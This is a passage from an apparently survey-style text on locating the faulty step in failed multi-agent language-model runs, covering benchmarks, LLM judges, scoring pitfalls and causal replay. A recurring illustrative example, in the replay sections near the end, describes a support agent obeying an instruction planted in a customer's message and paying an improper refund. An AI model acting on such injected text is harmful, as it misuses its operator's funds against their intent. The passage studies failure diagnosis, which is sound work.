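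Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, point out that traditional fault localization assumes discrete states, traceable runs and largely deterministic components. Systems built from language models often lack these properties.

Repeatability is the easiest to measure. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed multi-agent tasks three times each, with the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, set to zero. The original failure recurred in 68.0% of reruns, and in only 41.4% of cases did it recur in all three. A count over reruns may therefore mix different failures. If the original failure had a rare cause, the count will tend to point to whatever usually goes wrong with that task.

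Model-based diagnosis has a different difficulty, because machine-learned parts often lack a written specification. A partial specification is still useful. For example, a developer can require that the patient in the record match the patient on the order, or that a refund not exceed the price paid. But faults can go unnoticed if rules are missing, and a wrong rule can lead the developer to blame a stage that worked correctly. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), finds that explicit rules make an attribution easier to verify but often have to be rewritten for each kind of task. Some newer tools, such as AgentRx, generate the rules automatically.

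De Kleer and Williams also assume that a component's behaviour does not change over time, which excludes intermittent faults. A language model may supply the wrong dose limit today and the right one tomorrow, so "the planner is faulty" may be true of one run and not another. An investigator can avoid this problem by treating each recorded output, rather than each stage, as a component. The limit, the weight and the reading of the prescription were each right or wrong in the run under investigation, and later runs cannot change that.

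Counting can identify a fault that does not cause every run to fail. The surname search was suspicious although two of the runs that used it passed. Counting is therefore useful to a developer looking for recurring weaknesses, while logic is better suited to investigating a single accident with outputs that can be compared. Neither method will find a bad plan that breaks no written rule and occurs only once. A person or a language model has to read the trace to find it.

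## Language models that read the trace and name the faulty step

Reading failed runs closely is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts find the errors behind 184 failures, which took each expert between 23 and 31 hours. The researchers then tested whether a language model could find the errors from the trace alone. Many later researchers have adopted the paper's definition of the task and its benchmark, Who&When. The FAMAS evaluation also used runs from Who&When.

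The 184 failures come from 127 systems. Of these failures, 126 come from teams of agents that a program called CaptainAgent assembled, one team per question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system whose orchestrator directs specialists in tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. The assembled teams took at most 10 steps, while Magentic-One took up to 130. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

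### The earliest decisive error

Let τ be the trace of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that step with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and call the resulting trace τ(i,t). The mistake is a decisive error if the correction turns failure into success:

Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0

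A run can contain several such errors, so the label goes to the earliest:

t* = the smallest t for which Δ(i,t) = 1

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*.

In the medication case, the decisive error is the interpreter's misreading. *DCFA* (2026) argues for labeling the decisive error because it is the most useful place to repair the failure, and contrasts this approach with benchmarks that list every error in a trace. That is true for a developer who wants this run to succeed, but a hospital that wants a working dose check needs the full list of errors.

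The definition does not fully specify what happens after the correction. Zhang and his co-authors write that later actions change "to ensure correctness", which could mean that the later agents make no mistakes. Liao and colleagues instead let the run continue from the corrected step. Suppose an agent retrieves the wrong year's figures at step 3 and another adds them up wrongly at step 9, and either error alone would make the answer wrong. Step 3 is decisive if the later agents are assumed to make no mistakes. If the run simply continues, the overdetermination problem returns, because the sum may still be wrong after the figures are corrected, and the run may then have no decisive error.

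A language model that only reads the trace doesn't test whether a step meets the criterion for being at fault. According to *Who Broke the System?* (2026), it approximates the criterion by reasoning about the log and returns the step that seems to fit best. The experts who wrote the Who&When labels worked in much the same way.

### Three ways to read a trace

Zhang and colleagues compared three procedures:

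- *Whole trace at once.* The judge reads the complete log and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step.* The judge sees the log one step at a time and says whether the latest step is a mistake. The search ends at the first yes.
- *Binary search.* The judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step remains.

The table gives the results for GPT-4o, averaged over the two groups of runs and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task.

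| Procedure | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best results were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and they came from different procedures. A judge that read the whole trace at once had the most context for comparing the agents, but it was worse than chance at picking the step. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to language models' difficulty in retrieving a specific detail from a long text.

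In step-by-step reading, one false alarm ends the search. If the real error is at step 20 and the judge wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, it has a 38% chance of reaching that step. Binary search can't recover from a wrong choice. A 64-step trace requires six choices, so a judge that picks the correct half 90% of the time finds the right step 53% of the time. On the longest Magentic-One logs, all three procedures found almost none of the decisive steps.

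The judge's answer was often close to the labeled step. On the Magentic-One runs, it was within five steps of the label 43.1% of the time when the judge read the whole trace, and 33.6% of the time when it read step by step. When the judge first named an agent from the whole trace and then examined only that agent's steps, it found 12.3% of the decisive steps in these runs, up from 7.9% for step-by-step reading alone. This combined method used about 149,000 tokens per failure, compared with 17,000 for a single reading of the whole trace.

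The verdicts were more useful in aggregate than individually. All three procedures correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often in Magentic-One. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first, although a judge biased toward blaming the web-browsing agent would produce the same result.

### Showing the judge what each agent received

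Judging whether an agent was at fault requires knowing its input, but the Who&When logs contain mainly the agents' outputs. They omit the instructions given to each agent and the messages it could see when it acted. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers using such logs could not reliably attribute 21% or more of the failures.

The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 traces of failed runs, including the input to each step. The runs come from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and a single-model coding agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components. The best method that only read the traces gave GPT-4o tools to scan all the outputs and then open the full input and output of any step. With the correct answer or the test results available, it named the right component in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without them, the figures were 59.1% and 26.1%.

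Chen and colleagues then hid parts of the trace from the same judge.

| What the judge could see | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

With both removed, the scores are close to the early Who&When results, so part of the original difficulty came from the evidence rather than the judge. Recording every stage's inputs is probably the easiest way for a developer to improve attribution, but it is far from sufficient, because the judge still missed about 70% of the decisive steps when it had all the evidence.

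Reading the whole trace at once also identified the faulty step more often here than reading it step by step (28.1% versus 16.7%), the reverse of the result in Who&When. Chen and colleagues suggest that their traces were longer, so step-by-step reading eventually overloaded the model with accumulated text. The better method therefore seems to depend on the traces.

Early errors were the hardest to find. In the Magentic-One runs, the judge found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of the trace, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. A bad division of the task can look reasonable until much later, whereas a late error tends to leave a contradiction or a failed action close by.

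### When a checker misses the error

TraceElephant also uses a different rule for the label. It labels the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails, taking each component's job into account. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier whose job is to catch such inventions lets it through. The run was recoverable until the verifier missed the error, so TraceElephant labels the verifier's step. Who&When would label the step where the agent invented the fact, because correcting that step would have saved the run.

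The two rules also disagree about the medication case. The interpreter is at fault under Who&When's rule, but under TraceElephant's it is the planner, unless a later stage had the job of verifying the limit the planner supplied. The interpreter's misreading was still recoverable, because the system had a dose check to catch it. Once the planner supplied the wrong limit, the check would have passed the overdose even with the right patient's weight.

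Both answers are valid. TraceElephant's rule suits a developer who accepts that agents will sometimes invent facts and wants to know which safeguard failed to catch one. But an investigator can apply the rule only after working out what each component was supposed to check, and a team that fixes the verifier still has an agent that invents facts. Because the rules differ, the 14.2% on one benchmark and the 30.3% on the other do not measure progress on a single task.

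### Checking the trace against written rules

A judge can easily overlook a small contradiction in a long trace. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed at Microsoft that collects such contradictions before the judge gives its verdict. A language model first writes rules that the run should obey, basing some on the tools' specifications and any written policy, and others on the task and the steps so far. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test that a program or a language model carries out.

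In one retail run, an agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. A rule required this number to match the tool's output. It did not, so the system logged a violation with the lines that proved it. The judge then looks for the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure, and may disregard a violation if the context justifies it.

For each of 170 failed runs, Barke and colleagues labelled the first failure that the agents did not recover from. The table compares GPT-5 as an ordinary judge with the best version of AgentRx for each group.

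| Failed runs | Median steps | Judge alone | Best AgentRx version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixture from two older collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Choosing the best version separately for each row overstates the method's performance. For the cloud incidents, the top score came from a version that used a checklist of failure types but no log of violations. The gain is more convincing in the retail runs, which came with a written policy from which to derive rules. Diagnosing a failure cost about 18 cents with a cheaper version of AgentRx, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone.

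AgentRx also assigns each failure to one of nine types, some of which correspond to stages. One type covers an agent that misunderstands the user's goal and so makes the wrong plan. In the retail runs, a judge with only the checklist recognized this type 5.6% of the time, and adding the violations raised the figure to 61.1%. There were only six such failures. Neither version recognized any failures caused by missing information from the user, the most common type in the retail runs, where it accounted for a third of failures.

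The log can also mislead the judge, because checkable rules draw attention to whatever they happen to cover. In one cloud incident, a database query failed because of a server problem, but most of the logged violations concerned the choice of query and cluster. They directed the judge towards the agent's use of the tool rather than the broken server.

### Training a small model to find errors

General-purpose models have had little training in naming decisive steps, and expert labels are too expensive to produce in the numbers needed for training. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generated more than 2,000 labelled failures automatically, in two ways. For each failed run, a model proposed a correction to one step at a time, and the system continued from that step, until a correction led to success. For each successful run, the researchers corrupted a step, so they knew where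 the error was, and kept the result if the run then failed.

They used these runs to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. An answer in the required format earned a reward of

½ × exp(−(predicted step − true step)² / 2) + ½ if the agent was correct

The first term gives partial credit for near misses. A prediction one step off gets 61% of the credit for the step, and a prediction two steps off gets 14%.

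In the Who&When tests where models could not see the correct answers, training raised the small model's accuracy at naming the faulty step from 5.6% to 37.3% for the assembled teams and from 3.4% to 20.7% for Magentic-One. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, scored 38.8% and 19.0%. If these results hold, specialized training can make up for a large difference in size. But Chen and colleagues could not match the published scores when they tried to reproduce AgenTracer and three other methods.

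One AgenTracer example shows the kind of error the training targets. A system had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula in the first quarter of 2024, and gave the wrong answer. The untrained model attributed the failure to a conspicuous crash in a coding agent's program at step 6. The trained model attributed it to step 2, where a web agent had fetched a file with the wrong date, an error that became apparent only from evidence at step 11.

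### Errors a hundred steps back

Most of these traces are short compared with the work agents now do. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 natural failures in coding, travel planning, web use and other tasks. The median run had 145 steps. Typically, 48 more steps followed the error that caused the failure, and more than 100 followed it in 28.4% of the runs.

The label is the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired. If an agent faithfully carries out a bad instruction, the label goes to the step that gave the instruction. In one travel-planning run, an agent recorded nightly lodging prices as totals for a two-night stay. A later check corrected a different budget mistake but left the lodging total unchanged, so the error reached the final plan. The nearby correction could have led a reader to think the figures had already been verified.

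With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the three original procedures located between 3.4% and 7.6% of the root steps. The best existing method, which combines several analyses by vote, located 13.2%. On Who&When, the five existing methods in the study scored between 30.4% and 36.4% with the same model. The tasks and the trace lengths both differ, so length alone may not explain the drop.

The researchers' method raised the figure to 24.1%. It divides the trace into segments, summarizes each one and uses the summaries to choose suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps, along with any earlier instruction that led to them, and checks whether the error was already in the instruction, which helps to separate bad planning from faulty execution.

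On a subset of 200 runs, the researchers repeated the test with newer judges.

| Judge | Whole trace at once | LongRCA method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.5% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol found more than twice as many root steps as DeepSeek-V4-Flash when both simply read the trace. With the LongRCA method, the difference shrank to three points. For these long traces, selecting the evidence well helped more than switching to a stronger model, though neither came close to solving the problem.

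### Scores in late 2026

Two methods from October 2026 find the faulty step using a language model's internal activity rather than its written answer. They run the trace through an open model, record the network's activity at each step and calculate which step looks most like the source of the failure. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small additional network on about 2,500 traces to rank the steps. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) present SOAP, which learns what ordinary steps look like from failed runs whose faulty steps are unlabeled. It needs a small set of labeled runs only to adjust its settings.

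SOAP also corrects for what its designers call downstream contamination. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page and spent the following steps on failed attempts to recover. Those attempts look more abnormal than the click, so a method that scores each step separately tends to blame one of them. SOAP adjusts the scores as follows:

revised score = own score + γ × weighted average score of later steps

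The weights reflect how strongly the model attends to the earlier step when it processes each later one. The size of the correction is set by γ, a number between 0 and 1. A step's score rises if the model attended strongly to it while processing later, abnormal steps.

The table shows how often each method found the exact step. Jin and colleagues tested the first three. CHIEF, the method from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, used DeepSeek-V4-Flash here.

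| Method | Who&When, assembled teams | Who&When, Magentic-One | TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% | 29.4% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF | 39.8% | 24.1% | 23.5% | 25.2% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 35.7% | 27.0% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% | 35.7% | 23.2% |

SOAP's test used only half of the runs, including 29 from Magentic-One in Who&When, where one more correct answer raises the score by over three percentage points. The small differences between SOAP and ReCast therefore do not show which is better. The improvement over the first results for GPT-4o is large, since step-by-step reading with that model had found at most 25.5% of the decisive steps for the assembled teams and 8.8% for Magentic-One.

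Methods based on written reasoning have also improved. Liao and colleagues report gains of 4.4 points over the previous best for the assembled teams and 3.5 for Magentic-One. Their method works backwards from the visible failure to find the steps that contributed to it, then goes through those steps in order and marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where they corrected it. It searches separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and a model judges which of them, if corrected, would have prevented the failure.

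A shortlist of suspect steps may be enough for a person who will read the trace anyway. On the CaptainAgent runs in TraceElephant, ReCast's five highest-ranked steps included the one labelled as faulty 78.0% of the time. The traces average about 20 model calls, so five steps can cover a quarter of the run. ReCast's highest score, 91.4%, is on Who&When Pro, where researchers planted the errors, so it is weak evidence of how well ReCast handles natural failures.

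### The right agent for the wrong reason

In each of these benchmarks that scores both, judges name the agent more reliably than the step. This is partly because a system may have five agents and a hundred steps, so a random guess is more likely to be right about the agent. Failures are also unevenly distributed among agents. In LongRCA Bench, always naming the most common culprit for each type of task would score 40.3% without reading the trace. The LongRCA method scores 51.1% for the responsible role, only 10.8 percentage points higher.

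Naming the agent and naming the step also require different evidence. An agent's role is often clear from its outputs, so a judge can see that a failure concerned web searches and name the agent that does them. To name the step, the judge has to work out which of that agent's many searches went wrong and whether the agent's instructions were already wrong. In TraceElephant, hiding the agents' inputs from the judge reduced the number of correctly identified steps by about a third, but the number of correctly identified agents by only about a seventh.

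Language models that name the right agent often name the wrong step. When GPT-4o read whole traces in Who&When, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 8.7% of the time. Even if it named the right agent every time it named the right step, it named the wrong step in at least five in six of the cases where it got the agent right. The same calculation gives at least 54% for the best reading method in TraceElephant.

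In one Magentic-One run from the AgentRx study, the orchestrator wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and based its plan on a file it did not have. Much later, at step 51, a content filter blocked an action and the orchestrator gave an unsupported final answer. AgentRx attributed the failure to the filter. The orchestrator acted at both points, so a test that scored only the choice of agent would have accepted either explanation. A developer who relied on AgentRx's diagnosis would adjust the filter, but the orchestrator would still base plans on files it had failed to download.

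## What attribution scores measure

A judge's score is the share of its answers that match the labels. The score may be low because the labels were only one of several reasonable answers, or high because the judge could guess the labels without diagnosing anything.

### One run, several correct answers

Suppose an office assistant has to order 40 chairs for an event.

1. The interpreter reads the request and records 14 chairs.
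2. The planner picks a supplier and drafts an order for 14.
3. A checker, whose job is to compare the draft with the request, approves it.
4. The executor submits the order.
5. The executor confirms the order, after which the supplier accepts no changes.
6. The assistant reports that the chairs are on their way.

Three rules for choosing the faulty step each give a different answer, and a fourth rule, which ignores the content and always picks the last step, gives another.

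| Rule | Step | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive step | 1 | Read quantities more reliably |
| Missed check | 3 | Improve the checker |
| Last point of rescue | 5 | Confirm the quantity with a person before the order becomes final |
| Always the last step | 6 | None |

Who&When uses the first rule and TraceElephant roughly the second, so a judge that blamed the checker would be marked wrong on one benchmark and right on the other for the same diagnosis. The last point of rescue is the last step at which a different action could still have saved the run, and it need not contain a fault. For example, the executor was right to confirm the order for 14 chairs, given that the order it received had been approved.

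### Experts who disagree

Experts disagree even when they have the same instructions. For the MP-Bench benchmark in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three AI engineers independently examined 289 runs of Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, the two sources of the Who&When runs. The engineers marked every incorrect action, explained what was wrong with it and described what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours in total.

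Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Disagreement between two engineers reached about 60%. The researchers attribute this to different ideas of the correct strategy. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and objects when they start by writing code, while another accepts either approach.

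The engineers had to find every error rather than choose the decisive one, so some of the disagreement may arise simply because more thorough or stricter readers marked more steps.

Annotators agree more on other questions. *CatchBench* (2026) cites a benchmark whose annotators labelled each step as correct, neutral or incorrect and agreed 89.1% of the time. That figure covers all steps, including those nobody would object to. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators sorted failures on a software benchmark into categories that separate an agent's mistakes from defects in the task. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance with a maximum of 1, was 0.929. So experts may agree on the kind of failure and still disagree on which step was responsible.

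Instead of choosing one label, In and her co-authors rank the steps by how many experts marked them. They run a model three times, rank the steps by how often it names them, and compare the two rankings. The score adds up

gain₁/log₂2 + gain₂/log₂3 + gain₃/log₂4 + …

over the model's top five steps, and divides the result by the same sum for the experts' own ranking. In the simpler of two versions, a step's gain is the share of experts who marked it, so a match near the top of the list counts for more.

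By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 on the Magentic-One runs, compared with 0.24 for a random ranking, and 0.80 on the CaptainAgent runs, compared with 0.42. In and colleagues conclude that models are capable of attribution and that earlier low scores came from tests with a single correct answer.

The scores don't establish that, because the new measure is much easier to score well on. Suppose all three experts mark step 1 of the chair order, two mark step 3 and one marks step 5. A model that ranks step 3 first, step 5 second and step 1 third scores 0.87. Its first choice would score zero on a test whose only label is step 1. The researchers also used newer models than GPT-4o, which produced the main Who&When results, and they didn't score the same answers both ways. They did find that models are far better than chance at identifying steps that at least one expert objects to. Asking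 three different models once each also gave better rankings than asking any one of those models three times.

### Labels that position gives away

A judge can also match labels without understanding the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. A run succeeds if the company's database ends in the right state. A program can therefore replay a failed run and test, after each step, whether the correct actions would still produce that state. If an action makes this impossible, the program has found the last point at which the run could have been rescued.

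Of 596 failures, only 66 (11.1%) contained such an action. Most of the rest were omissions. In one, the agent looked up a customer's details and then transferred the conversation to a human without making the reservation change that the task required. Nothing the agent had done made that change impossible.

For omissions, Naagarajan and Streif label the step where the agent gave up. This is reasonable because continuing the task at that point could have saved the run. But it places the label at or near the end, where a judge can find it without diagnosing the failure. Always naming the last step was right for 67%, 88% and 96% of the failures in three sets, but for 15% and 41% in two sets from other agents.

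Among failures with a replay-verified step, the advantage of position disappeared. The best position rule was right 44% of the time and a random guess 43%, although this test had only 38 failures.

Some judges did badly on these sets because they applied a different rule. Mistral-Small-24B, an open model, tended to look for an early root cause and matched 41% of the labels for one airline agent. After the researchers explained that omissions were labeled at the point where the agent gave up, it matched 85%, still below the 88% achieved by always naming the last step.

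Naagarajan and Streif propose a correction that needs only the labels and the length of each run:

positional lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

Each candidate rule always names the same step, either the first, the middle or the last. To avoid choosing a rule with hindsight, the researchers select the best one on a random half of the runs, test it on the other half, and average the results over many such splits. They also test whether the lift is larger than chance would explain.

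A method with no lift may still have read the run, but its score is no evidence that reading helped. After the correction, two judges still had lifts of 9 to 33 percentage points on written solutions to maths problems, where the position of the first error is hard to guess.

The share of failures with a verifiable last point of rescue depends heavily on the system. It was 7.6% for a coding agent and 87.4% for an agent handling telecom customers. If a benchmark does not report this share, its users cannot tell whether a label marks a damaging action or the place where the agent stopped.

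### Errors that researchers plant

Planting an error in a successful run removes much of the doubt about where the failure began. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Who&When Pro* to build 12,326 failures from text, image and video tasks. They replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, added an instruction to the agent's prompt that made it commit an error, and let the run continue. They kept the run only if it then failed.

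The *Who&When Pro* dataset card lists 17 types of error in six categories, including perception, planning, action and verification. These categories resemble the stages of a composite system more closely than many earlier lists do, although misunderstanding the task counts as a reasoning error.

The labels have better causal support than an expert's opinion, because the original run succeeded and the altered one failed. Chance may still account for some failures, since the agent makes new choices after the planted error and could make a separate mistake. A more serious problem is that planted errors can look different from the steps around them.

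Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, propose four tests for such problems:

- *Input restriction:* can a program predict the label from a fragment of the run, such as one step's text or its position?
- *Cue following:* if the researchers move a telltale cue but leave the error in place, does the judge's answer change?
- *Residual accuracy:* how often is the judge right when a program that uses only the cue is wrong?
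- *Aggregation:* does the ranking of two methods survive a different mixture of failures or a different scoring rule?

The input-restriction test used a trained classifier that scores each step by weighing only the words in that step, then picks the step with the highest score. Among the text systems in Who&When Pro, only ALFAgent and smolagents record the agent's reasoning at each step. The classifier found the planted error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, which does household tasks in a text game, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of smolagents. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors.

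In one of these runs, the agent opens a drawer, finds it empty and notes that it must keep looking for a book. The next step contains planted reasoning that the book "has been accounted for" and that the agent should go to the sofa to put it down. A person would normally recognize the error by comparing the two steps, but the classifier picked the right step without seeing the earlier one. The planted reasoning contains "already", "so" and "now", which are among the words that most increase a step's score.

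Xu and Gao acknowledge that the mistake may be so plain in the text of some planted steps that a careful reader could spot it there. In such cases, a judge can get a top score without checking the step against the rest of the run.

A second cue in ALFAgent is that the recorded reasoning stops at the planted error. Naming the last step with reasoning is right in 310 of the 311 runs. Two small Qwen models that Xu and Gao trained on ALFAgent labels reached 99.7% to 100% on tasks that were not in their training data.

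The researchers then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error. This moved the cue, which was the last step with reasoning, but not the error. The trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on the labels, lost 4 and 9. The trained models seldom switched to the new cued step and mostly chose other late steps. The researchers would therefore have missed their dependence on the cue if they had counted only answers that followed it.

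A step's position alone predicts many labels in the rest of the benchmark. Choosing either the last or the second-to-last step, depending on the system, gives the correct label for 51.4% of all 6,257 text runs. For two video systems, always choosing the last step averages 63.3%, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1.

The aggregation test shows how planted errors can also distort comparisons between methods. AFTraj, another benchmark, mixes planted and natural failures. The table gives the share of faulty steps that each method found. The probe is a trained classifier that takes the internal activity of a Qwen model as input.

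| Method | All (163) | Natural (55) | Planted (108) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 62.0% | 30.9% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.1% |
| Word classifier, one step at a time | 50.3% | 20.0% | 65.7% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall, but GPT-4.1 is much better on natural failures. It also found 46 of the 81 errors the classifier missed. The probe ranks above DeepSeek V4 Pro only if planted failures make up more than 63% of the test, and they make up 66%. Task type may explain part of the pattern, because every coding failure in this test is planted.

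A scoring rule can give two methods similar scores even when one is exactly right far more often. In Aegis, the task is to identify the set of faulty agents. Accusing every agent scores 49.2% on F1, a common measure that balances missed culprits against false accusations, and GPT-4.1 scores 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 identifies exactly the right set in 20.7% of cases, compared with 1.5% for accusing every agent.

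### Scores that hold up

Who&When is less vulnerable to these problems because its failures are natural and experts chose the labels, but a step's position still helps predict which one they labeled. Naagarajan and Streif tested a stronger family of rules that always name the same step number. They chose the number using half of the runs and tested it on the other half. It was right 26.0% of the time for the assembled teams, where the second step worked best, and 13.4% for Magentic-One. Subtracting these figures from the published scores gives the following lifts in percentage points.

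| Method | Assembled teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step | −0.5 | −4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | +6.0 | +5.6 |
| CHIEF | +13.8 | +10.7 |
| ReCast | +19.4 | +19.9 |
| SOAP | +21.6 | +21.1 |

The original results for GPT-4o were therefore no better than guessing a well-chosen step number. The later specialized methods still do clearly better than that, so position alone does not explain their progress. The smaller lifts are less certain. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna's advantage on Magentic-One is about three runs.

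In their own analysis, which used the simpler position rules, Naagarajan and Streif found that chance was unlikely to explain the lift in six of ten published results on Who&When. AgenTracer's lift passed this test for the assembled teams but not for Magentic-One.

ReCast's 91.4% on Who&When Pro is much less convincing. Jin and colleagues trained it on about four-fifths of that benchmark's text tasks and tested it on the rest. More than half of the benchmark's text runs come from smolagents, where 95% of the errors can be identified from the wording of a single step. Xu and Gao did not test ReCast, but a network trained on these labels could have learned to find errors from the same wording.

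Comparisons that change only what the judge sees are more robust. When Chen and colleagues hid the agents' inputs from the judge in TraceElephant, the runs and labels stayed the same, so the drop in accuracy cannot be due to the position of the labels.

Their finding that judges miss early errors is harder to interpret. Early errors may be difficult to recognize, but a judge that tends to name late steps would produce the same pattern. Xu and Gao found signs of this tendency in GPT-4.1. Of its 128 wrong answers on ALFAgent, 87 named a step after the error, and on one video system it named the last step in 744 of 748 runs.

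The failures in LongRCA Bench are natural, and most of the labelled errors come long before the end of the run. Zhang and colleagues' method therefore could not have reached its 24.1% by spotting planted text or always choosing the last step, which makes that score better evidence of diagnosis than ReCast's 91.4%. The score may even understate how often the method was useful, because an answer that differs from the label can still name a step whose correction would have saved the run. Checking this requires correcting the step and running the system again.

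## Re-running the system from the suspected step

To find out whether correcting a step would have prevented the harmful outcome, an investigator can use replay, which means restoring the system to its state just before that step, making the correction and letting the system continue. Replay suits agents better than component repair does because the agent can choose new steps after the correction.

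A language model's outputs are partly random, so the investigator has to run many continuations with and without the change and compare how often they fail. Suppose a support agent followed an instruction planted in a customer's message and paid an improper refund. The investigator restores the system to its state just before the agent decided to pay, removes the instruction and lets the agent continue 20 times. If the agent pays the refund in 2 of those runs, but in 14 of another 20 with the instruction left in, the instruction made the refund much more likely.

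The second group of runs is needed because a failed run may succeed on a second try without any correction. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a model received a task in pieces and did worse than when it got the whole task at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's recorded messages. In 63.7% of 237 such conversations, at least one replacement improved the result.

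For one of their five models, they also compared 219 replacements with new, unedited reruns. The edited run did better in 57 cases, worse in 35 and the same in 127. They then took the replacement with the largest effect from each of 60 conversations and repeated it twice. Even with the model's temperature at zero, only 43 of the 60 had the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) all three times.

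### Five things to change

Causal Agent Replay, a tool that Shah published in June 2026, offers five kinds of change, each of which answers a different question.

| Change | What happens at the chosen step | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the step | The same model decides again from the same information | Could the decision easily have gone the other way? |
| Force an action | The investigator chooses the action | Would this action have prevented the harm? |
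| Alter an observation | The investigator replaces what a tool returned | Did the tool's result mislead the agent? |
| Edit the history | The investigator changes earlier messages | Did something the agent had read lead to the harm? |
| Swap the model | A different model takes over | Would another model have avoided the harm? |

AgenTracer's automatic labels came from forced corrections. Removing the planted sentence edits the history. Such edits need care because they change what the agent reads but not the outside world. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) warn in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a corrected history may not fit a world that the error has already damaged. If an agent has deleted a file, removing the message that prompted this doesn't bring the file back, so the agent continues from a situation that could never have arisen.

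### Redrawing a step and everything after it

To find the responsible step, Shah's method redraws the model's decision at each step, because redrawing adds nothing from outside the system. The method keeps the earlier steps as recorded, samples a new decision from the model and runs the system to the end, repeating this many times. It then calculates how far the rate of bad outcomes falls, with a confidence interval, which is the range of effects compatible with the results.

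But resampling one step also resamples every later one. Suppose the support agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. Each time it reaches the decision, it has a 40% chance of obeying the planted instruction.

| Redrawn step | Runs that end in a refund |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% |
| Decide to refund | 40% |
| Call the refund tool | 100% |
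| Write the confirmation | 100% |

Redrawing the lookup also gives the agent another chance at the decision that follows. It therefore appears to prevent 60% of the refunds, as many as redrawing the decision, even though the lookup had nothing to do with them.

Shah's point-of-commitment rule picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last step where deciding again could have prevented the harmful outcome. In the example, it is the decision to refund, because the agent always pays after that.

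In the medication case, the rule attributes the overdose to the planner, even though the planner was not a cause under the but-for test. Suppose again that the interpreter misreads 1% of prescriptions, the planner supplies a wrong dose limit 0.1% of the time, and the executor fetches the wrong weight 10% of the time. Redrawing the interpreter's step reduces the rate of overdoses to about 0.1%, and redrawing the planner's step reduces it to about 10%. Redrawing the executor's step leaves it at 100%, because the wrong limit is still in place. The two methods disagree about the planner because the but-for test keeps the executor's recorded error, whereas replay runs the executor again, and it usually fetches the right weight.

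The stage that the rule identifies can also depend on the number of runs. If the support agent backs out at the tool call 5% of the time, 20 runs would probably be too few to distinguish this effect from zero, and the rule would identify the decision. With several hundred runs, it would identify the tool call.

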